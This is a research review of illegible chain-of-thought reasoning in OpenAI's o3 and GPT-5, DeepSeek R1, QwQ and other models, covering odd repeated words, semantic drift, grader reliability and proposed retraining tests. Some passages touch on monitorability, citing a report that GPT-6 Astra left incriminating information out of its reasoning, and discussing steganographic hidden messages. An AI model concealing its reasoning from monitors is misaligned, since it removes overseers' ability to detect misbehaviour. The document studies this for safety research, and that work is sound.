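Words that carry no information could still give the model extra positions for computation. In the comments on 1a3orn's post, Arun Jose, who has studied unreadable reasoning in several models, suggested that the odd words might help in this way and expected o3 to do worse without them, "though not much worse". Schoen agreed at the time. Schoen has since said that the identical repetitions almost certainly do nothing, but still thinks some other uses of the same words help. Both base their views largely on reading transcripts. A better test would be to delete a word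 as soon as it appears and let o3 continue, an experiment Schoen has said would be interesting.

### The repetition came later

The most repetitive passages come from the finished o3, which went through capabilities training and then safety training. OpenAI later released a few transcripts from between the two stages. According to Schoen, words like "Myself" and "Redwood" are common in them, but strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" are much rarer than in the finished model's reasoning. This surprised Schoen, who concluded that the extreme repetition came almost entirely from safety training.

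The transcripts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published from that point in training fit this description. One includes the concern that people "can inspect vantage of conversation". Another has "(makes illusions)" inserted into a sentence about o3's reward. Odd words already appear in these transcripts, but one at a time, in sentences a reader can roughly follow.

OpenAI's safety training for o3 included imitation of written chains of thought. It seems odd that this would make the reasoning less readable, and Schoen doesn't explain why it would. Perhaps the new examples disrupted o3's old way of reasoning without teaching it to reason in the new style on hard problems, and it repeated itself when no next step was much more likely than the others.

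The timing weakens the idea that outcome reward selected the repetition. If repeating "disclaim illusions" had given o3 useful room to compute, or helped it abandon a failing approach, capabilities training should have made it common, because o3 was then rewarded for solving hard tasks. The timing also makes it less likely that the loops are vestigial tokens, left over from something reward had reinforced. Reward could also have had little effect within a loop, because after several repetitions the next word is almost certain and the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero. Training could mainly affect whether the model enters the loop and when it leaves.

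Schoen gives no figures for the difference, and OpenAI released only a few of the earlier transcripts. Those transcripts also don't show which part of safety training was responsible. We can't tell from the timing whether reward selected the individual words, because they had already become common during capabilities training. Safety training may have made the model loop on words it already used.

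### Showing o3 its own words

One reader tested how o3 reacts to its own odd words by asking it to invent a sudoku and scattering "marinade", "disclaim", "illusions" and similar words through the request. o3 started on the puzzle without mentioning them. When the reader used random words such as "glitch", "quantum" and "buffer" instead, o3 commented on them, and they influenced the result. The reader tentatively concluded that o3's odd words have no meaning for it and just push its internal activations in a simple direction.

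A second reader tried the same random words and got a weaker result. o3's reasoning mentioned them only once, in a plan to give fewer digits for "a more glitchy feel". The random words may have been a poor control, because a sudoku with a "glitch" theme makes more sense than one with a "disclaim" theme. The second reader then used ordinary words with similar meanings, such as "renounce" for "disclaim" and "sauce" for "marinade". o3 ignored most of these too, so it may have ignored "marinade" as it would any word that doesn't fit a request. Training data contains plenty of stray text, and models may learn to skip it. The second reader also noted that users see only a summary of o3's reasoning, which may omit remarks about the wording.

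Another objection, from Schoen, is that OpenAI's models keep the user's prompt and their own reasoning in separate channels. A model could ignore "marinade" in a prompt and still use it in its own chain of thought, so the test can't show what the word does in the model's reasoning.

In an experiment that partly answers this objection, nostalgebraist asked o3 to think about a string of its own odd words, beginning "marinade parted illusions", until it worked out what they meant. o3 counted letters, tried the initials and looked for synonyms. It then lapsed into the 14 repetitions described earlier, wrote "(lol)", and went back to looking for a code by shifting the initials through the alphabet. It never mentioned that it had been producing the same words it was trying to explain. This happened within the chain of thought, so the separation between channels can't be the whole explanation.

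The result makes it unlikely that o3 has private meanings for the odd words that it could translate. But a model can use something without being able to describe it. DeepSeek V3 answers better with dots, and there is no reason to think it could explain what it stores at each one. Blocking the odd words while o3 reasons would be more informative, but OpenAI doesn't let users change the probabilities of specific tokens in its reasoning models.

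### The same words in GPT-5

METR found some of the same vocabulary in GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months after o3. During a programming task, GPT-5 wrote "Now we also must ensure marinade", followed by a requirement to call a particular language model. METR saw many mentions of "marinade" but couldn't establish what it meant. A reader who asked GPT-5 got the answer that the word was shorthand for a requirement that has to be "baked into" the solution. This fits the sentence, but GPT-5 could have inferred it from the sentence, as a person could. Another reader who asked several times got various unrelated answers.

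GPT-5's habits overlap with o3's, but GPT-5 also wrote stray quotation marks where a word should have been, which readers had not seen in o3.

GPT-5 probably inherited "marinade" from o3, so the word's appearance in both models is weaker evidence that something made it especially likely than if they had arrived at it separately. OpenAI might have built GPT-5 by continuing to train o3, or taught it to imitate o3's reasoning before its own reinforcement learning. 1a3orn thinks imitation is likely. It would explain why the words survived even if they never helped GPT-5 answer questions, because a model copies the useless parts of its examples along with the useful ones.

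A third possibility is that both models started from the same base model. This alone explains less, since o3 hardly used the words at the start of capabilities training. But a base model can have a hidden tendency to favor certain words. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes the SPAR team's attempts to produce gibberish, in which "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" appeared in several independent runs from the same starting model.

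Whichever explanation is right, 1a3orn argues that o3 and its relatives should count as one piece of evidence about reinforcement learning, not several. Schoen says that gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, doesn't use the strange words, and guesses that OpenAI filtered them out. If the model did use them, outside researchers could delete them or retrain it without them.

There is less evidence about wording for OpenAI's later models. Two published chains of thought from GPT-5.2 have a clipped style like o3's but none of its strange words. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a different oddity, the non-English words that Apollo counted. Schoen says the newer GPT-5 models reason in much more conventional prose, and sees this as a reason to suspect that OpenAI trained their chains of thought to read that way.

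In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor for misbehaviour than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning, in which a model hides a message in ordinary-looking text. Reasoning can become harder to monitor without any odd words, because a model can write in plain English and leave information out.

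### Is drift the default?

Schoen, nostalgebraist and 1a3orn have argued about whether o3 is typical. None of them claims that it invented a whole new language, and Schoen and nostalgebraist agree that its loops look useless. Schoen claims that outcome-only reinforcement learning causes significant semantic drift unless developers act to prevent it. nostalgebraist thinks the result depends on how the model reasons before this training and on the details of the training. 1a3orn largely agrees with nostalgebraist.

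Schoen's best evidence is that o3's use of "watchers" and similar words changed during capabilities training. Schoen compares the reasoning at that stage to personal notes on a phone, written in a shorthand that has evolved until nobody else can read it. Only the o3 evidence bears directly on semantic drift, because the reports on other companies' models describe gibberish and mixed languages, which don't show that words changed their meanings. DeepSeek-AI described R1-Zero's reasoning as hard to read and used examples of readable reasoning to train R1. Meta saw gibberish increase after successful attempts reinforced it. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* also reports unreadable passages in R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, though faulty hosting probably explains much of the gibberish in R1.

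nostalgebraist's best evidence is how readable other companies' models are. Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models all write reasoning much closer to ordinary English than o3's, in nostalgebraist's experience. Some are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. On the same chemistry question, R1 worked through the naming of a compound in fluent sentences, while o3 wrote "Let's vantage illusions parted." If a simple training recipe usually led to reasoning like o3's, other companies should have ended up with it too. R1-Zero came from such a recipe, and nostalgebraist finds even its reasoning much more readable.

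nostalgebraist also sees overused phrases in the replies that OpenAI's models write for users. One version of GPT-5.2 often announced, sometimes in a heading, that it would say something "gently (but firmly)". A company's training could produce such verbal habits in replies and reasoning alike, in which case o3's vocabulary would need no explanation specific to reasoning.

1a3orn adds evidence from DeepSeek V3.2, whose reasoning becomes terser as it gets longer. When the model shortened animal names in a logic puzzle, it often saved no tokens. "Dog" is one token, while "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations but would have taken 89 with the full names. The model also wrote a Chinese phrase for "don't know" with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a typical mistake for someone typing Chinese phonetically. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating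 hasty human notes. This is good evidence against an efficient new code in that model, even though its penalty for length could have encouraged one. It is weaker evidence against semantic drift, since a model could begin with human shorthand and then gradually change what the words mean.

Nostalgebraist and Schoen disagree about why the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models is readable. Anthropic has said that it supervised the chain of thought directly in earlier models but stopped with the Claude 4.5 generation, which first learned from the earlier models' reasoning. The newer models stayed readable, which nostalgebraist takes as a sign that a readable starting point can be enough. Schoen replies that Claude is a poor test of what happens without pressure on the chain of thought, because Anthropic accidentally let the systems that assigned reward see it in some of its training, and because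 copying earlier models passes on the effects of their supervision.

o3's safety training causes trouble for a simple version of Schoen's view. OpenAI applied pressure to the chain of thought, and the reasoning became more repetitive, so readable reasoning in another model isn't necessarily a sign of such pressure. Schoen answers that imitating examples and rewarding readable text are different kinds of pressure. That is a reasonable distinction, but it makes it harder to infer how a company trained a model from the way its reasoning reads.

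nostalgebraist's main complaint is that Schoen's view doesn't seem to rule anything out. If a model's reasoning is unreadable, that supports the default. If it is readable, the developer may have used a countermeasure that nobody outside the company knows about. Schoen had treated R1 in both ways, first as an example of unreadable reasoning and then, when nostalgebraist called it readable, as a model that DeepSeek-AI had corrected. Schoen's response was that R1 was partly corrected and still had some unreadable passages.

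Schoen has a similar complaint about the other side, which can attribute each strange case to a mistake in training or hosting. Such explanations come after the fact, and in Schoen's view they could not have predicted the non-Latin words in GPT-5.3-Codex. The SPAR experiments give some independent support to the idea that training details matter, since changing the training settings determined whether the same small model wrote gibberish. But the runs were short, and the experiments tested for gibberish, not for changes in meaning.

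Much of the disagreement comes from what each side can observe. Someone who has read hundreds of chains of thought, as 1a3orn has, would notice "marinade" immediately but might miss a word like "aggregator" that looks normal in its sentence. The readability of other models is therefore good evidence that o3's most obvious strangeness isn't the default, but weak evidence that their use of words hasn't drifted. Checking for drift would require checkpoints from training runs where the starting model and any pressure on the chain of thought are known, and o3 is the only model for which the exchange offers such a comparison.

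Repeating a training run would also help to show what reward selects. Suppose two runs start from the same model and produce equally good solvers, but one solver uses "watchers" for the grader and the other uses "aggregator". Reward may then have favoured thinking about the grader, with the particular word arising by chance.

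## When a chain of thought turns to gibberish, does the gibberish matter?

Nobody outside OpenAI can edit o3's chain of thought and see what happens to its answers, so researchers have tested models that anyone can run. In the best-known study, Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), QwQ-32B did much worse when it had to answer without the unreadable part of its reasoning. But the test also removed readable reasoning, and Jose's results for DeepSeek-R1 probably came from a faulty server. Other researchers have proposed a fairer test, which nobody seems to have run yet.

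### Fourteen models and a chemistry question

Jose gave 14 models questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, without the usual answer choices. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six versions of Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1. Jose split each chain of thought into pieces of about 5,000 characters and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each piece for illegibility. A score of 1 means the text is clear, and Jose considers text that scores above 5 hard to monitor.

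Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote unreadable passages and then gave a readable answer. One question asked how many products form when a certain bromobenzene reacts with a strong base. R1 began in plain English (scored 1). Later it wrote "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D" (in a passage scored 5). Near the end it wrote "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" (in a passage scored 8), and then reached the answer 2 in the middle of more nonsense.

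Jose thought reinforcement learning probably caused the gibberish, because DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote any, whereas R1 and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI built from the same base model, often did. Gibberish was more common late in a chain and on harder questions. Jose doubted that this was because the models lost track of long texts, since they became coherent again as soon as they wrote the answer.

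### Cutting QwQ's reasoning short

To test whether the gibberish was useful, Jose cut QwQ's chains at the first piece that scored 6 or higher. When he gave QwQ the text before the cut and made it answer immediately, wrong answers rose by 36%.

The abstract of the accompanying paper instead reports a 53% drop in accuracy. The two figures are compatible, because one is the rise in wrong answers and the other is the fall in right ones. Suppose QwQ got 40% of the questions right with its full chains. A 53% drop would leave about 19% right, and wrong answers would rise from 60% to 81%, which is about 35% more. The real numbers may differ, because the grader also counted some answers as partly correct, but 40% is realistic, since R1 got 37% of these questions right in Jose's run.

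The test compares gibberish with no further reasoning. To compare gibberish with readable reasoning, Jose also had QwQ answer each of 100 questions 100 times and checked whether its more legible chains led to the right answer more often. The correlation between legibility and correctness was positive on some questions and negative on others. It averaged 0.061, which would account for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness. The differences between questions may not mean much either, because with 100 answers per question, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction.

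A correlation near zero is weak evidence that the gibberish does nothing. If QwQ tends to write gibberish when it is stuck, those attempts would fail more often anyway, which could hide any benefit of the gibberish. Errors in the legibility scores would also pull the correlation towards zero.

Jose considered three explanations for the gibberish. He thought it was unlikely to be an efficient private code, because chains written in such a code should have done better than readable ones. He rejected at least the strong form of the idea that it was a meaningless by-product of training, because cutting it lowered accuracy. He preferred an explanation he called vestigial reasoning, in which the tokens carry no reasoning themselves but trigger forward passes where useful reasoning happens.

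Jose describes something closer to a place for the model to compute. Biddulph, who introduced the term, replied that vestigial tokens could help the finished model only because it is used to seeing them and could do worse without them.

Jose also suggested that such text might become unreadable because reinforcement learning acts mainly on the few tokens that carry the model from one line of reasoning to the next, and much less on the words around them. He based this on the experiments that trained models on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. If he is right, gibberish should work no better than ordinary language, and training a model to write readably should barely reduce its performance. Jose saw the readable and capable Claude models as support for this, but added that they may have had less reinforcement learning for long reasoning.

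### The server behind R1's gibberish

Jose ran R1 through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosting companies, and his requests went to one called Targon. nostalgebraist had used R1 a lot and had rarely seen anything like Jose's examples, except from badly configured servers. Those servers produced what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", text whose words look almost randomly drawn from the model's vocabulary.

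For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the first 100 GPQA questions, with three attempts at each, but used a different inference provider, Novita. GPT-4o again graded the chains of thought.

| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (nostalgebraist) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or higher | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
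| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No chain from Novita scored above 5, and only three scored 5. GPT-4o described those three as moderately legible and mainly criticized their repetition and chemical notation. Jose's paper reports that 29.4% of R1's chains scored above 7, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from Jose's data.

Jose had suspected that the companies with readable chains were serving a cheaper, less precise copy of R1, but as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita both used 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek no longer offered R1, so nostalgebraist had no official version to compare them with. That makes the accuracy figures important, because a faulty set-up should make a model worse. With about 300 answers from each company, the four-point rise in correct answers could be chance, but the fall of more than 11 points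 in wrong answers probably isn't.

The difference was largest where the gibberish was worst. On questions where Targon's chains averaged 7 or higher, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This makes it hard to believe that R1 needed the gibberish to solve those questions. It doesn't show that the gibberish caused the errors, since a faulty server could have caused both.

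Jose found the rerun convincing. He conceded that faulty serving had contaminated his results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have measured how well R1 performed on each company's servers before choosing one, rather than relying on OpenRouter's labels.

He still defends the cutting test and the repeated samples, both of which used QwQ. He thinks QwQ's results depend less on the hosting company, though he isn't confident of this. He also objects that poor accuracy doesn't prove that gibberish is useless, since gibberish could help a model reach the answer but help less than readable reasoning would have. nostalgebraist agrees, and says the rerun was meant to show only that R1 does at least as well with readable reasoning. nostalgebraist suspects that the gibberish from Targon was also no better than stopping early, but didn't test this.

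Jose's argument about the cause is now weaker too. If a server fault produced R1's gibberish, the contrast between V3 and R1 is little evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero might have had the same problem, which is hard to check because hosting companies no longer offer the model. That leaves the two Qwen models, and QwQ is the only one in which Jose tested whether the gibberish was useful.

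### What the cut removes

Suppose a model has to work out 17 × 24 × 38 and writes this chain:

1. 17 × 24 = 408.
2. Lantern the parted, ottoman but hill Tuesday.
3. 408 × 38 = 408 × 40 − 408 × 2 = 16,320 − 816.
4. That is 15,504.

Jose's method would cut the chain at line 2 and prompt the model for the answer. The model would often fail even if line 2 were pure noise, because removing line 3 would force it to multiply 408 by 38 without writing anything down.

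A commenter on Jose's post raised this objection, and predicted that accuracy would fall little if a capable language model removed only the nonsensical words. Jose repeated his test with pieces of 500 characters instead of 5,000 and got similar results. This shows that the loss did not come from cutting readable text in the same piece as the first gibberish. It doesn't answer the objection, because the cut still removes every later piece, including the readable ones.

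Researchers could measure the problem by cutting QwQ's readable chains at the same points and making the model answer. If accuracy fell just as far, the original loss would not be evidence that gibberish helps. Accuracy would probably fall a lot, since Qwen3-32B solved only a third of one set of competition problems when He and colleagues stopped its ordinary reasoning halfway.

Jose also tried letting QwQ continue reasoning after the cut, which seems fairer than demanding an answer. But QwQ very often wrote at least as much new reasoning as he had removed, so the test no longer showed what the old reasoning had contributed.

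Deleting only line 2 has the opposite weakness, because the model can copy the answer from line 4 whether or not line 2 helped it find line 3. The experimenter could also delete line 4, so that the model has to finish the subtraction itself. Suppose the model is then right 90% of the time with line 2 and 84% without it. The six-point difference could be due to line 2 being useful or to a familiarity effect.

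Familiarity effects can easily be this large. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* mentions an exploratory test in which researchers asked a model to divide its reasoning into blocks. They changed none of the words, but accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell by 7%. Jose's cuts were more abrupt and often left the text mid-sentence. He doubted that this explained the loss, because by that point the text seldom had well-defined sentences.

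### What the graders were grading

Jose's test also depends on GPT-4o recognising gibberish. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post from April 2026, checks whether it does. Its author first reran R1 through Novita and, like nostalgebraist, found no gibberish. GPT-4o still gave Jose's original chains much the same scores, so a change in the grader can't explain the difference.

The highest-scoring chain in the new R1 data, with a 5, was a long derivation in organic chemistry. R1 worked out which groups were attached to a ring, then went back and forth over whether each one pointed up or down, and considered more than once whether the question required this. The text is tedious and indecisive, but a chemist could follow all of it.

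With QwQ, by contrast, a new run produced chains that GPT-4o rated at least as illegible as Jose's. But when several other models graded the same chains with the same instructions, they disagreed considerably. If the score depends this much on the grader, so does the point where Jose's method cuts a chain.

GPT-4o also gave high scores to text that was not gibberish. QwQ often switched to Chinese, and chains with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to score highly. GPT-4o's explanations often mentioned the change of language. The author had another model translate a sample of the foreign passages, and it judged almost all of them coherent in context. Chains with many hesitations, such as "wait" and "hmm", also tended to score highly, although a reader can follow a model that changes its mind. Repetition did not seem to affect the scores.

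The cutting test could therefore have cut some chains at the point where QwQ switched to coherent Chinese, or where it wrote that an earlier step might be wrong. All of the discarded text might have been ordinary reasoning. Nobody has counted how often this happened, but it is another reason accuracy could have fallen even if real gibberish is useless.

Length also distorts the comparison. In a comment on Jose's post, the same author describes giving QwQ a complete chain of thought, generating several answers from it, and comparing their accuracy with QwQ's usual accuracy on that question. Chains with higher illegibility scores led to more correct answers, as one would expect if gibberish helped. But the effect disappeared when the author controlled for length. Longer chains have more room both to reach the answer and to become unreadable, since illegibility increases towards the end.

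*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines legibility differently, separating it from coverage, which is whether the chain contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. In the multiplication example, line 2 makes the chain less legible. If that line is noise, the other three lines still have full coverage, but if it encodes a step, a reader who understands only those three misses part of the reasoning. The legibility score is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the gibberish matters.

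*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* instead tests whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning. This measure shouldn't penalise reasoning in Chinese if the weaker model reads Chinese. But it wouldn't show whether the stronger model used a passage that the weaker one couldn't follow.

### Retraining on the edited chains

Several replies to Jose recommend the same remedy, which is to let a model get used to the edited text before testing it. In Biddulph's version, an experimenter would:

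1. collect chains of thought and answers from the original model;
2. delete the unreadable tokens, or replace them with dots in case the model was using them as filler;
3. train the model on the edited chains with the original answers;
4. compare its accuracy with what it was before.

If the tokens did nothing, Biddulph expects the retrained model to do about as well as the original. Fabien Roger, who ran the paraphrasing experiment in Anthropic's post, suggests a similar test that trains on the edited outputs. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, from a SPAR team, credits him with a version that starts from the base model, before reinforcement learning. One copy would train on the unedited chains and another on chains without the gibberish. This comparison would be cleaner because neither copy would have already adapted to the gibberish and both would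 receive the same amount of training.

The different edits answer different questions:

| Edit before retraining | If accuracy stays the same | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the odd tokens | The model can do without them | They carried meaning or gave the model room to compute, or the edit removed something else |
| Replace them with dots | The model doesn't need their meaning | Their meaning mattered, or the model can't easily learn to use dots |
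| Paraphrase them in plain words | Ordinary language works as well | The paraphrase lost something, or the exact tokens mattered |

If accuracy stays the same after deletion and retraining, the tokens may still have been useful to the original model, because retraining can teach it another way to reach the same accuracy without them. The result would show only that the model doesn't need the tokens.

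### Training Claude on paraphrases

Roger had already run the paraphrasing version of this experiment on readable reasoning to find out whether a model could hide information in how it writes its text. For example, it might use a numbered list to record one result and a bulleted list to record another, then rely on that choice later.

Anthropic collected 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each one in a standard style. The researchers trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the rewritten chains and another on the originals, then compared the two on MATH problems. Their accuracy was very close. Jose puts the loss from paraphrasing at about 3–4%. Copies trained to answer with an empty chain, or after counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly. So the model needed the content of its reasoning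 but made little use of the exact wording, if any.

The small loss could have several causes. If the paraphrases left part of a hidden code intact, the loss would understate how much the model relied on it. But paraphrasing can also damage ordinary reasoning. In one example, the model correctly found that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then wrote that it would double-check the computation. The paraphrase replaced that remark with "This is wrong", followed by the same check. A model trained on such text might learn to reject correct results.

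*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) measures how often paraphrases go wrong in this way. GPT-5.1 compared 100 original chains with their paraphrases in each of three subjects and judged the reasoning equivalent in 98% of cases for science, 93% for mathematics and 92% for logic. The researchers inspected the failures by hand and found that detailed derivations sometimes lost subtle points. A drop of a few points after retraining on paraphrases is therefore weak evidence of hidden reasoning.

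Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle the dispute about gibberish, because that version of Claude wrote normal prose. But one of its side experiments gives a reason to be cautious about the deletion test. The researchers removed words at random from the chains before training a weaker base model on them. Removing 5% of the words reduced accuracy slightly, and removing 20% reduced it much more. Accuracy fell about equally for paraphrased and original chains, so the damage probably came from the gaps in the text, not from breaking a hidden code.

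An unreliable grader could do similar damage to the retrained model by deleting coherent Chinese or useful abbreviations along with the gibberish. A good control would be to retrain on other chains with an equal number of ordinary words deleted.

### Two predictions

Roger predicted with 90% confidence that deleting the unreadable text and retraining would reduce performance by no more than 3% in any of the models Jose studied. He guessed that more careful deletion would keep the loss below 1%. He also rejected Jose's statement that the gibberish is useful to the model. He thought it shouldn't count as useful if its only benefit is to keep the text familiar.

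Jose expects a smaller loss than in his cutting test, but more than 3% for models whose chains are at least as unreadable as o3's. His main reason is that even capable models can't reliably separate useful tokens from useless ones. An editing model might delete o3's "watchers" along with the "disclaim" and "illusions" around it. When he asked a Claude model to explain one unreadable passage, the reply was only that it was confused.

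Jose meant to run such a test but never got around to it. The SPAR team calls it the more rigorous way to check whether their models used the stray tokens, but didn't run it either. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have run it on a model whose own reasoning turns to gibberish.

A related study, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), compares models trained on correct written solutions to synthetic school maths problems with models trained on shuffled solutions, solutions to other problems, or no solutions. The solutions contain no odd tokens, so the results can't show whether gibberish is useful. They do show that the look of a text can be a poor guide to whether its reasoning is valid. The model trained on correct solutions sometimes gave a right answer after invalid reasoning. On problems with 15 operations, 95% of these invalid solutions passed every superficial check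 and failed only when a program checked their meaning. On problems with 23 operations, 51% did.

QwQ is the obvious model for the retraining test, because its weights are public and its high illegibility scores reappeared in the second run. But Jose estimates that about half of QwQ's chains are fairly legible, and his prediction is about models as unreadable as o3. A small loss in QwQ would support Roger's view without proving Jose wrong.
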